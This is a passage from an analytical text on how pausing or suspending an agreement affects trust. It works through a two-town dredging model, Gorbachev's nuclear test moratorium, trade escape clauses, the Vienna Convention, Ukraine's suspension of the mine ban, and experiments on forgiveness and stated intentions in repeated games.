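The arithmetic runs the other way when Netherton halts something it was free to continue. Suppose Overton's trust is only 0.4 when Netherton announces that it will stop digging gravel. If a trustworthy town would do this with probability 0.5 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.1, Overton's trust should rise to

0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.77.

That takes it well past the 0.5 needed for the bridge.

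Overton's trust stays at 0.4 if it cannot tell whether the digging has stopped, a problem that also arises when a company halts the training of an AI model inside its own data centre. Trust also stays at 0.4 if Netherton gives up nothing by halting, because an untrustworthy town would then be just as ready to announce a halt. When Overton can see the halt and it requires some sacrifice, the effect on trust depends a lot on what else the pausing party gains. If Netherton's mayor is courting the regional press, and Overton thinks an untrustworthy town would halt its digging with probability 0.4 for the headlines, trust rises only to 0.45 and the bridge is still not built.

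### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–87

In June 1985, three months after becoming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan to propose that both countries stop testing nuclear weapons. On 28 July he told Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop alone from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also stopped testing. This was a restraint pause, since neither country had an obligation to the other to end underground tests. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, count four renewals, the last in January 1987. The moratorium ended after the United States tested that February. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months it lasted.

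Reagan responded by offering to let a Soviet team measure an American test in Nevada. US officials hurried the invitation out before Gorbachev's public announcement to counter what they called a Soviet ploy, and the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed it as a distraction. But the officials hadn't invented the offer for the occasion. *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (Matlock, 1985), a memo that Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff wrote ten days before Gorbachev's letter, mentions that the State Department already had orders to prepare an invitation. Both governments could plausibly call their own offers sincere, but they treated each other's as publicity.

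Many of Washington's reasons for doubt match ways a restraint pause can fail to inform. First, the halt seemed to require little sacrifice from the Soviets. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that they had finished their tests and had no more to do, and some American officials believed that Moscow had conducted an unusually large number just beforehand. Bidgood and Revill add that the Soviet programme of new strategic weapons had slowed by then, while the American one, begun in 1981, was well under way.

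The halt also looked staged for publicity. It began on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985) noted, and Gorbachev announced it on television the day after writing to Reagan. Matlock later explained that when the Soviets expected no agreement, they typically went public at the same time as they made an official approach. A leader who cared only about Western opinion would have found such a pause attractive too.

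Many officials also distrusted any moratorium without verification, and they remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had abruptly ended an earlier one. Gorbachev tried to address this on 5 December 1985, when he wrote that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the administration "suddenly" began listening, because the Soviets had refused for 25 years to let foreigners look around their most sensitive military sites. The magazine also called the proposal deliberately vague.

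The administration listened but still refused, and in a White House statement of 19 December 1985, held in the Reagan Library, it repeated the invitation to Nevada and put better verification ahead of any limits on testing. Four days later it went further, declaring in a presidential directive that the United States would have to test nuclear weapons for as long as it and its allies depended on them for their security. The administration had held much the same view before Gorbachev came to power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, a State Department official wrote in December 1984 that a total ban was a long-term objective, that the government doubted anyone could verify it, and that without a totally reliable treaty, testing helped keep the American deterrent credible. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hobble the Strategic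 Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which Reagan had decided not to trade away. Soviet papers from 1986 suggest that they were at least partly right.

So the American refusal is poor evidence of what Washington inferred about Gorbachev. Even a president certain of Gorbachev's sincerity might have kept testing, because he wanted the weapons the tests were for. On this one issue, the United States behaved as an untrustworthy type would in Kydd's game, because it kept testing while the Soviet Union held back. Reagan's answer, as reported in NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*, was that he was willing to join a permanent ban once the United States could match Moscow militarily.

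The argument that the halt required little sacrifice grew weaker with time. A country that has just finished a series of tests can easily skip five months of testing, but skipping 19 months is harder, particularly while its rival goes on testing. FBIS (1986), the American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev had designed the extension of August 1986 mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in the West. Its analysts also noticed him making unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public, and thought he might be facing pressure to resume testing. Even a halt meant as propaganda is a better signal if it loses the leader support at home.

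Weak evidence can add up when an act is repeated. Suppose an American analyst in 1985 gave Gorbachev a 10% chance of being sincere, learned nothing from the original announcement, and thought a sincere leader twice as likely as a cynical one to grant each renewal. Four renewals would have multiplied the odds of sincerity by 16, raising the probability from 10% to 64%. Real analysts would have raised their estimates less, because the same motive could explain all four renewals. Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argues that Moscow's persistence despite American resistance began to break down Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman found this effect mainly among the American public and the allies, and among only a few officials in the Reagan administration.

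Later acts seem to have done more to change officials' minds, and several of them avoided the moratorium's weaknesses. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In 1988 they visited each other's test sites and measured explosions together, and in 1990 the two governments ratified a pair of testing treaties from the 1970s. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. Destroying missiles in front of foreign inspectors is harder to reverse than a moratorium, which a government can end in an afternoon. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine describe the making of this treaty as a matter of accepting vulnerability, which an untrustworthy party would be least inclined to do. Soviet troops then began to leave Afghanistan, and at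 the end of May 1988 Reagan told reporters in Moscow that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era.

The moratorium, the treaty, the withdrawal and Gorbachev's reforms at home overlapped and all came from the same leader, so their effects can't be separated. The moratorium may have mattered chiefly because it put test limits back on the agenda, so talks were already under way when trust improved for other reasons.

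Bidgood and Revill offer a contrast from 1991, when the roles were reversed. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and withdraw others from its ships, whether or not Moscow followed. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev reported that many senior Soviet officials doubted the American offer and needed persuading. But the two countries had signed a major arms treaty two months earlier, the Soviet Union had finished modernising its forces, and it badly needed the money. Trust was higher than in 1985, and the Soviet Union had much less to lose by matching American restraint. This comparison covers only two episodes, and Bidgood and Revill warn that their small set of cases limits generalisation. It does suggest that a party hoping for a matching pause should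 consider what its partner would give up by matching, as well as how sincere its own pause appears.

### Domestic choices and one-sided first steps

Between 1985 and 1988 Gorbachev also released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile and relaxed censorship. These steps may have been more convincing because they were not concessions to the United States. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic choices are often better than steps such as arms reductions for building trust between rivals. Domestic choices can indicate a state's intentions abroad without giving an untrustworthy rival an opening to exploit.

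In Kydd's game a trustworthy town hesitates because the value of dredging depends on what its partner does. Suppose instead that Netherton can abolish a subsidy to its gravel company. A council that cares about the river will gladly do so even if it trusts Overton very little, but a council that means to strip the riverbed will not. The decision hardly depends on fear of Overton, so a large reform is no riskier than a small one and Netherton doesn't need to calibrate the gesture.

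A domestic signal bears only indirectly on the shared commitment. Netherton might have cut the subsidy to balance its budget. Overton has to judge how well a council's attitude to gravel companies predicts its attitude to neighbours, and it may get this wrong.

The same reasoning shows when a one-sided first step can work. Suppose Overton is so suspicious that it will not dredge this year, and Netherton considers dredging alone to win it over. With the payoffs tabulated above, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy Netherton would both lose α by doing so. The untrustworthy town would, if anything, be more willing to accept that loss, because it expects to exploit Overton over the bridge. Overton therefore can't use pure self-sacrifice to tell the types apart in this game.

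A one-sided step becomes informative when a trustworthy party would value it whatever the partner does. Gorbachev's moratorium may have been such a step. A Soviet leader who wanted to spend less on the arms race lost little by not testing, even while the Americans kept testing, but one who hoped to win the race would have lost a good deal. Observers may therefore learn more by asking who else would have been willing to take the step than by asking how much it hurt the party that took it.

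### Private reassurance

In Kydd's model, players judge each other only by their actions. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) builds on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model and lets one side send a costly message before either acts. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. The older one has a single, possibly mistaken, memory of whether the other group behaved aggressively last time, and decides whether to send the message, a private reassurance.

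When reassurance requires a moderate sacrifice, peaceful senders offer it only if their memory is alarming, and even then only some of the time. Hostile senders copy them just often enough to keep the receiver indifferent between risking peace and not. As in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, the receiver will risk peace only above a certain level of trust, and the message brings its trust exactly to that level. If the message required less sacrifice, so many hostile senders would copy it that it would no longer reassure the receiver, and nobody would send one that required much more.

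Reassurance of this kind makes conflict between two peaceful groups less likely to begin, but it doesn't shorten conflicts that have begun. The second result depends heavily on the assumption that each player remembers only one thing, so a conflict can end only when someone misreads an aggressive act as a peaceful one.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov suppose there is a small chance that a message and what followed it will become public. If the public learns of a success, both groups can settle into permanent peace, because everyone afterwards expects peace. A public failure can lead to permanent distrust, and even when it doesn't, it can make later receivers more suspicious and conflicts longer.

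Bidgood and Revill also advise governments to raise a unilateral step in private before announcing it, though their reason is that a surprise announcement looks like a stunt. By either reasoning, the mayor of Netherton should probably speak to Overton before she posts her letter, and offer something that costs her town money, such as paying for a hired dredger this spring. If Overton turns her down, nobody else needs to know, and she can try again. A public offer is better only if onlookers would treat a single success as a reason to start afresh.

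## Pauses permitted in advance by escape clauses and treaty law

The mayor's letter is hard to interpret partly because the two towns never agreed when either could miss a spring, or what it would owe for doing so. Trade agreements usually settle this with an escape clause. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) asked why governments accept such clauses even though every exception makes a promise less reliable.

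In their model, two governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over import barriers. The temptation to cheat varies from year to year because a price shock or a change in domestic politics can strengthen the firms that want protection. Neither government can predict this pressure. Each year a government can comply, break the agreement, or use the escape clause by paying a fixed fee to raise its barriers. If the government pays the fee, its partner tolerates the suspension because it may need the clause itself one day, but if the government raises barriers without paying, the partner stops cooperating for good.

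### What the fee has to do

Suppose a town gains 4 points by suspending its dredging in a normal year and 12 in a crisis, while its neighbour loses 6 in either case. Each town has a crisis one year in ten, and a point next year is worth 0.9 points today.

| Fee | In a normal year | In a crisis | What a paid suspension reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Suspends and pays | Suspends and pays | Nothing |
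| 8 | Dredges | Suspends and pays | There is a crisis |
| 15 | Dredges | Stops without paying, which ends the agreement | Nobody ever pays |

The fee has to be more than 4, or the towns will suspend every year. It also has to be less than the agreement is worth to a town in crisis. With no agreement, both towns would stop every year. Each would gain an average of 4.8 points a year from stopping (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12) and lose 6 from its neighbour stopping, leaving it 1.2 points a year worse off than if both always dredged. With a fee of 8, a town gains an average of 0.1 × (12 − 8) = 0.4 points a year from its own suspensions and loses 0.6 from its neighbour's, so it is only 0.2 points a year worse off. The agreement is therefore worth 1 point a year to each town, or 9 points today counting from next year, so a town in crisis will pay the fee of 8 to keep it.

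At a fee of 15, the clause would make no difference. Even if both towns then dredged every year, the agreement would be worth 1.2 points a year, or 10.8 today, while a town in crisis gains 12 by stopping. The first crisis in either town would therefore end the agreement, after about five years on average. Any fee between 4 and about 8.5 would work. Since nobody receives the fee in this model, the towns would do best to set it just above 4.

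Rosendorff and Milner conclude that an escape clause with a well-chosen penalty for using it makes an agreement more durable, and they also think it makes one easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that the longer parties expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms. An escape clause makes the terms less final, and neither side knows at the outset which will need it first, so both have less reason to bargain hard.

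They also claim that cooperation can survive however little the parties care about the future, because the fee can always be lower. But they count a paid suspension as cooperation. If a point next year were worth less than about 0.74 points today, a town in crisis would refuse to pay even 4, and at any lower fee neither town would ever dredge. A clause with a low fee can also do harm before anyone uses it. Helfer argues in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that states willing to cooperate invest less in an agreement if they fear that others will escape it.

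Payment is good evidence against one of the five readings of a pause, that the town is preparing to leave. A town that means to leave next year has no reason to pay 8 points to stay in the agreement. Payment shows that the town gained a lot by stopping, but not why. An untrustworthy town that could gain 9 points in an ordinary year by exploiting its neighbour would pay the fee as readily as a trustworthy town in a crisis. A "crisis" in the model may also be no more than pressure from a powerful lobby.

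### When only one side knows how bad things are

Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study what happens when only the government itself can observe the political pressure it faces. In their model, as in real trade agreements, a government promises to keep a tariff below a ceiling, and an escape clause gives it a higher ceiling for exceptional times. If governments can use the clause without giving anything up, it is worthless, because every government will always claim that times are exceptional. It can then set any tariff below the higher ceiling, and the lower ceiling no longer constrains it.

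They consider three ways to discourage governments from using the clause. One is to require a government that uses it to apply exactly the higher tariff, which is more than a government under mild pressure wants. Another is to require a payment to the trading partner. The third is to make the government wait before using the clause again. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) rule of this kind, a government that has protected an industry under the clause must wait as long as the protection lasted before doing so again.

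A required wait between suspensions deters misuse only if a party expects to need the clause again soon. If the towns had no fee but barred each other from suspending two years in a row, a town that suspended in a normal year would gain 4 points and lose about 1, the value of having the clause available the following year. The wait would have to be eight years to deter that. A town that had a real crisis during those eight years might leave the agreement, which the clause was supposed to prevent.

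### Paying for a pause or proving the need for one

The escape clause in Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, let a government restrict imports that were seriously injuring an industry. The exporting countries were entitled to compensation and could retaliate if they got none. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They turned to the antidumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970, because those rules let them tax unfairly cheap imports without compensating anyone. Many also persuaded exporters to limit their own sales, which let the exporters charge higher prices.

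This pattern is weak evidence for the theory that governments avoid clauses that require compensation. Article XIX also had the strictest standard of proof, so the counts can't show whether governments avoided the compensation or the scrutiny. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, a currency agreement, better illustrates how a clause can become too hard to use. As its members moved towards monetary union, they became less willing to let each other adjust their exchange rates, and in 1992 Britain and Italy left.

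When governments created the WTO in the 1990s, they banned the export limits and removed the exporters' right to compensation or retaliation for the first three years of an Article XIX suspension. Rosendorff and Milner interpret this as a lower penalty for using Article XIX, meant to draw governments back to it. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Seeking Escape* (2009), instead sees a change in kind, finding that practice moved from compensation towards appeals to exception, in which a government asks to be excused because of its circumstances. Such an appeal depends on someone verifying that the trouble is severe and came from outside.

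Payment makes up for some of the partner's loss and requires no investigation, but it doesn't establish whether the town had a good reason to suspend. A rich town can afford to suspend for a poor reason, and a town with a wrecked dredger may be unable to pay at all. Proof addresses whether the reason was good, but it doesn't compensate the partner. It also requires that Overton's engineer be able to inspect the dredger and that both towns accept the findings. An outsider can't verify the private pressure in Bagwell and Staiger's model, so a clause covering that sort of trouble probably still needs a fee.

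### The grounds in the Vienna Convention

Arms control treaties seldom have escape clauses, and New START, which Russia suspended in 2023, has none. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. A state that wants to pause such a treaty has to rely on general law, most of which is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The law professor Robert Kolb lists the convention's grounds for suspension in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). Each ground suggests something different about the state's motive.

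| Article | Ground for suspension | What partners learn if the claim is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | The treaty allows it, or all the parties consent | The party is staying within terms that its partners accepted |
| 58 | Some of the parties agree to suspend the treaty among themselves | Those parties have a common reason, which the rest may have to work out |
| 59 | The parties have concluded a later treaty | They have replaced the old bargain and are still cooperating |
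| 60 | Another party has committed a material breach | More about the accused party than about the one suspending |
| 61 | Performance is temporarily impossible | An outside shock has stopped a party that might otherwise have performed |
| 62 | Circumstances have fundamentally changed | The party could perform but no longer accepts the bargain, and may be on its way out |
| 63 | The parties have cut diplomatic or consular ties that the treaty needs | The quarrel may have nothing to do with the treaty |

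Lawyers interpret the grounds for acting alone narrowly. A state can plead impossibility only if it physically cannot perform. It also cannot plead an impossibility or a change of circumstances that its own breach caused, which is the Vienna Convention's version of Pelc's test that the trouble must come from outside. Article 62, on changed circumstances, applies only if the circumstances that changed were an essential basis of the state's consent, the parties did not foresee the change, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Kolb writes that no international tribunal has found these conditions met since the Convention came into force.

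Netherton's leaking dredger would not qualify as a ground under either article, because it still runs. The list also does not cover hard bargaining, or pressure on a government from its own firms, which is the case trade negotiators write escape clauses for. Many harmless reasons for a pause are therefore not legal grounds, and a partner should be slow to treat the lack of one as a sign of bad faith. A party without a legal ground can still ask the others for consent, and its failure to ask may reveal more than its lack of a ground.

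Article 65 also requires a state that wants to suspend a treaty to notify the other parties of what it proposes and why and, except in urgent cases, to give them at least three months to object. Between two towns, the same rule would mean giving notice in December of a pause in March.

### Ukraine and the mine ban

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, signed in 1997, bans its parties from ever using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Ukraine has been a party since 2006. Russia never joined, and has laid huge numbers of mines across Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022.

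President Volodymyr Zelensky put into effect a decision to withdraw Ukraine from the mine ban treaty on 29 June 2025, according to Цензор.НЕТ's *Тихий про відмову від зобов’язань за Оттавською конвенцією*. But under Article 20 of the treaty, a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war is over. In July parliament voted for a suspension instead, with 299 deputies in favour. Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* reports that the suspension will last until Russia's armed aggression completely stops. Ukraine probably chose suspension because a withdrawal would have taken effect too late to be useful, so the word "suspend" is weak evidence that it intends to return.

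Ukraine gave the other parties almost no explanation. Its one-sentence notice, which the UN circulated as *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention without naming an article. It is dated 18 July, a day after the suspension was supposed to begin. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) describes a draft law that gives the reasons. The draft relies on Article 62. It claims that Ukraine joined the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States pledged not to use force against it, and that the invasion removed an essential basis of its consent.

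The claim faces several obstacles. The mine ban applies "under any circumstances", has no suspension clause, and allows no reservations (exceptions a state makes for itself when joining). Kolb considers whether the right to withdraw might imply a right to suspend, since suspension is a lesser step. Even then, he argues, a suspension would have to wait until the war ended, as a withdrawal would. Ukraine could not cite Russian breaches either, because Russia is not a party.

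The lawyers disagree about whether Ukraine can rely on changed circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues that Ukraine could have foreseen some war when it joined, and that this is enough to defeat the claim. Kolb's test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, and he thinks it possible that they did not foresee a war of aggression by a state free to use mines. Human Rights Watch also cites Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which leaves aside questions that arise from an outbreak of hostilities. If Article 73 applies, Ukraine loses the ground it named, though the article does not itself forbid a suspension. Kolb considers the claim under Article 62 very uncertain but not hopeless. He is firmer that both the Vienna Convention and customary law required Ukraine to involve the other parties before its suspension could take effect.

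### How the other parties answered

No court was available to decide the matter. According to Responsible Statecraft, a senior UN official told the parties in late July that they would have to settle any dispute themselves. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), from the parties' December meeting in Geneva, records what they sent to the UN.

| Party | Date in 2025 | Form of response |
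|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Switzerland | 17 October | Objection |
| Norway | 20 October | Objection |
| France | 20 October | Communication |
| Australia, United Kingdom | 23 October | Statement |
| Ireland | 11 November | Letter reporting an objection it had made directly to Ukraine |
| New Zealand | 25 November | Communication |
| Colombia | 4 December | Objection |

More than 150 other parties are not on this list. Their silence does not necessarily mean they approved, because objecting meant criticising a country under invasion. The Swiss objection, which Kolb translates, shows how carefully a critic had to write. In it, Switzerland acknowledges Ukraine's difficult situation and condemns both Russia's war and its use of mines. Switzerland then declares that the suspension is incompatible with the mine ban and the Vienna Convention and has no legal effect. It also urges Ukraine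 to keep working as a party and hopes for dialogue.

The meeting took a similar position. It affirmed that the mine ban does not allow suspension, called on Ukraine "as a State Party" to engage further, and invited it to continue a cooperative dialogue. Ukraine is not on the list of states that attended. Although the meeting refused a temporary pause to a state under attack, it accepted that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, none of which was at war, had a sovereign right to leave permanently. It noted "with regret" that they were withdrawing.

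Ukraine's case could hardly be stronger on Pelc's two tests, since the trouble is severe, came from outside, and can be verified by anyone. The result therefore looks perverse under escape-clause theory, but a mine ban differs from a trade agreement. A trade escape clause makes sense because a crisis makes performance much harder for one party without making it much more valuable to the others. In the towns' example, a crisis raises the gain from stopping from 4 to 12, while the neighbour still loses 6. The mine ban's drafters closed the exit in wartime because that is when a state most wants to use mines and when civilians most need protection from them. Mines do most of their harm where there is fighting and for decades afterwards.

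Kolb wonders whether strictness will now make states hesitate to join such treaties, for fear of being trapped in a war against an enemy that is not bound. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, fears that if the parties tolerate one wartime suspension, others will follow. Rosendorff and Milner's model allows for both dangers, but judging which is greater here requires some estimate of how often parties will face such a war.

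### The position in 2026

The suspension and the rejection both stand. On 4 April 2026, LB.ua's *МЗС пояснило відмову від зобов’язань України за Оттавською конвенцією* (2026) reported that Heorhii Tykhyi, the foreign ministry's spokesman, had defended the suspension by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which is not among the Vienna Convention's grounds for suspension. He also said that the issue was not reciprocity but protecting Ukraine's people "here and now". Three days earlier, Kolb had explained the suspension as an attempt to restore reciprocity with Russia.

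The difference affects when the pause should end. If Ukraine wants only to match Russia, it could resume the ban once Russia stopped laying mines, but if it wants mines for its own defence, it will keep them for as long as it fears attack. The end date parliament chose fits Tykhyi's account better. It depends on an event that other states can observe, but that Ukraine does not control and that may not come for years. Tykhyi also called the obligations outdated, which suggests that Ukraine may not expect to resume them.

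Since then, Ukraine has continued to do some of what the treaty requires. It gave the other parties an updated plan for clearing mined land, which their December meeting welcomed. But the meeting also listed Ukraine, along with Greece, as failing to comply with the duty to destroy old stockpiles. The Landmine Monitor, a research group set up by anti-mine campaigners, found that Ukraine was using and making new mines, including some that are 3D-printed and some dropped by drones. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports these findings and still describes Ukraine as a party.

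None of this reveals much about whether Ukraine is trustworthy in Kydd's sense, because almost any government facing such an invasion would be tempted to do the same. The other parties can learn more from whether Ukraine sends a delegation to their next meeting, reports where it lays its mines, and keeps to its plan for clearing the old ones.

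## Experiments on lapses, gestures and trust

Few people outside the Kremlin could be sure why Gorbachev halted his nuclear tests, so it is hard to say how much Washington's reaction depended on his reason. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows whether a lapse was deliberate and can repeat it with the reason hidden from the partner, claimed by the player who lapsed, or shown to the partner. But the players are mostly students, and a lapse costs them only a few cents.

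### Lapses that may have been accidents

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their choices. In each round, players chose whether to pay 2 points to give their partner a larger benefit. After every round there was a 7/8 chance that the same pair would play another, so games averaged about eight rounds. The probability that a choice would be reversed was 1/8 in most sessions and 1/16 or zero in the others. Players could see when the computer had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's. At the highest error rate, a player who always meant to cooperate would let a partner down about once a game.

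The table covers the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

| Benefit per point paid | Error rate | Rounds with cooperation | Players who overlooked a partner's first defection | Players who resumed cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
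| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The first row lists two figures for overlooked defections because Fudenberg and colleagues give one in their text and another in a table. Both are far below the other figures in that column for games with errors. At a benefit of 1.5, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, so players had little reason to be patient. When the benefit was high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, about two thirds of players overlooked a first defection.

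The players seem to have been reasoning well. In the sessions with a benefit of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, the researchers estimated that 23% of players always defected. Assume the other 77% meant to cooperate until someone provoked them. A habitual defector would appear to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second with probability 1/8 × 7/8, because the computer would have to reverse the first choice and leave the second alone. A cooperator would show the same pattern with the same probability, 7/8 × 1/8. The defection therefore only cancels the evidence from the first round, and a partner who shows this pattern is still 77% likely to be a cooperator. A second unprovoked defection in a row would lower that to 32%.

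Many players acted as if they had made this calculation. The most common cooperative strategy in those sessions was to retaliate only after two defections in a row, and in the final questionnaire many players said they had attributed a first defection to error. Against the mix of strategies in use, a player following this strategy could expect to earn 29.7 points, compared with 24.0 for one who stopped cooperating for good after a single defection and 21.0 for one who always defected. At a benefit of 1.5, the order was reversed and always defecting earned the most.

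Patience also came more from calculation than from kindness. The players later divided money between themselves and a stranger, and those who gave more had been no more likely to overlook a first defection.

A partner who always excuses the first lapse gives the other an incentive to lapse once. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a player could have done slightly better by defecting in the opening round and then playing a lenient strategy. The gain was only 0.2% at a benefit of 4, but about 5% at a benefit of 2. Players did not use these strategies, perhaps because the idea did not occur to them in a 90-minute session, whereas Netherton has had years to think about it.

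Lapses also affected how players treated their next partner, who had played no part in them. Players whose last partner had opened by defecting cooperated in the first round with their next partner 65% of the time, against 72% for those whose last partner had cooperated. This modest effect suggests that when one member of a larger group suspends its part, the others may become slightly warier of each other.

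The sessions without errors resemble an announced suspension in that the partner knew a defection was deliberate. Only 42% of players overlooked the first defection. Because of Netherton's letter, Overton can't assume that the town forgot to dredge, which was the most common kind of reason players had for being patient, so any patience Overton shows has to come from the reason Netherton gives.

The experiment has held up when repeated, though cooperation rates have differed. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2016 repetition by Camerer and colleagues, with players at Caltech, as successful because it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. But when Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, used the same rules in Nottingham with a benefit of 2, people cooperated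 in only 33% of rounds, compared with 49% at Harvard. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the students or the lengths of the games. The comparisons between treatments are therefore more reliable than the percentages in the table, which are a poor guide to how patient any particular partner will be.

### Seeing an intention and hearing one claimed

If players are patient because a defection might be an accident, they should be even more patient when they can see that it was one. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) tested this by showing each player what the partner had meant to do as well as what the partner did. The rules and the 1/8 error rate stayed the same.

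Cooperation rose almost to the level of games without errors, and exceeded that level at the lower benefit. When a partner's intention and action differed, players responded to the intention 82% of the time. They also used more simple strategies that look back only one round, presumably because they had less need to guess.

Some players still cared about results. When the benefit was only 1.5, about 15% used a strategy that punished well-meaning partners whose moves had gone wrong. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked falling behind, or may have feared that the partner would expect retaliation for the accident and defect first. The second explanation is the danger of misunderstanding that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, though here it arises even when both players know that the lapse was an accident. When the benefit was 4, about 19% used a strategy that retaliated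 only if the partner had both meant to defect and done so.

Players who expect to meet again seem to care more about intentions. Rand and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Charness and Levine, in which people met only once. In that experiment, 59% rewarded a well-meaning partner when the outcome was good, but only 28% did so when it was bad. If repeated dealings also make towns care more about intentions, Overton will judge an honest failure more gently in a yearly dredging agreement than in a single project like the bridge.

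Overton can't see Netherton's intentions, however; it has only a letter. Arechar and colleagues came closer to this situation in an experiment with 312 people, about half of whom had to attach a message to every move. The message could report only which action the player had chosen. Partners saw the message and the action at the same time, and senders could lie.

| What players learned about intentions | Benefit per point paid | Cooperation without this information | Cooperation with it |
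|---|---|---|---|
| The computer showed them (Rand and colleagues) | 1.5 | 32% | 60% |
| The computer showed them (Rand and colleagues) | 4 | 59% | 75% |
| The partner stated them (Arechar and colleagues) | 1.5 | 25% | 21% |
| The partner stated them (Arechar and colleagues) | 2 | 33% | 44% |

The fall from 25% to 21% could easily be chance, though cooperation in the first round fell further, from 39% to 28%. At the same benefit of 1.5, true information about intentions nearly doubled cooperation, while unverified claims did not increase it. The size of the difference between these effects is uncertain because the two experiments used different students, and Rand and colleagues took most of their comparison sessions from the earlier Harvard experiment. The direction of the difference is consistent with partners caring about intentions but knowing that people lie about them.

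More than nine players in ten lied at least once, although most of them lied in no more than 30% of their messages. Only 24% of the defections that came with a claim to have cooperated were real accidents when the benefit was 2, and only 8% were when it was 1.5.

Partners were less likely to cooperate after a player repeated an excuse. When the benefit was 2 and a player defected but claimed to have chosen cooperation, the partner cooperated next time in 52% of cases if the player had cooperated in the round before and sent a matching message. If the player had offered the same excuse in the round before, the partner cooperated in 16% of cases. At a benefit of 1.5, the figures were 31% and 7%. Two accidents in a row are possible but rare with an error rate of 1/8, whereas a habitual liar offers the same excuse every round.

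Partners were less patient with players who admitted a defection than with those who called it an accident. When a player defected after a round of cooperation at the higher benefit, partners cooperated 29% of the time if the player admitted it and 52% if the player claimed an accident. In the short run, then, lying brought more cooperation than admitting the defection. The comparison is imperfect because players chose their own messages, and the partners who reached one kind of situation may differ from those who reached another. Still, such an admission is the closest thing in the experiment to a bare notice of suspension, because the partner learns that the stop was deliberate but not the reason for it.

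Players became more candid as a game went on, mainly in rounds after their partner had admitted to defecting. They admitted to fewer than half of their first defections, but to about 60% of their defections overall. Arechar and colleagues think many of the later defections were punishments. A player who punishes another wants the other to notice. The same reasoning applies to a reciprocal suspension, since Netherton learns nothing from Overton's refusal to dredge if it mistakes the refusal for a shortage of money.

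If Overton's council acted on these results, it would give some credit to Netherton's first explanation and very little to an identical one next year, and it would send the engineer both times.

### When a partner stops partway through

Nobody has promised anything in these games, so we can learn little from them about the sense of being wronged that Gilbert describes. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello looked for it in three-year-olds in *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role in a Joint Commitment* (2018). Pairs of children agreed to play a game together, and the game was interrupted partway through. In one version the partner stopped for selfish reasons, in another she did not know how to do her part, and in a third the apparatus broke.

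The children's reactions depended on why their partner had stopped. They protested when she had deserted them, tried to teach her when she seemed not to know what to do, and blamed the apparatus when it was at fault. Under Gilbert's theory, adults should respond in roughly the same ways.

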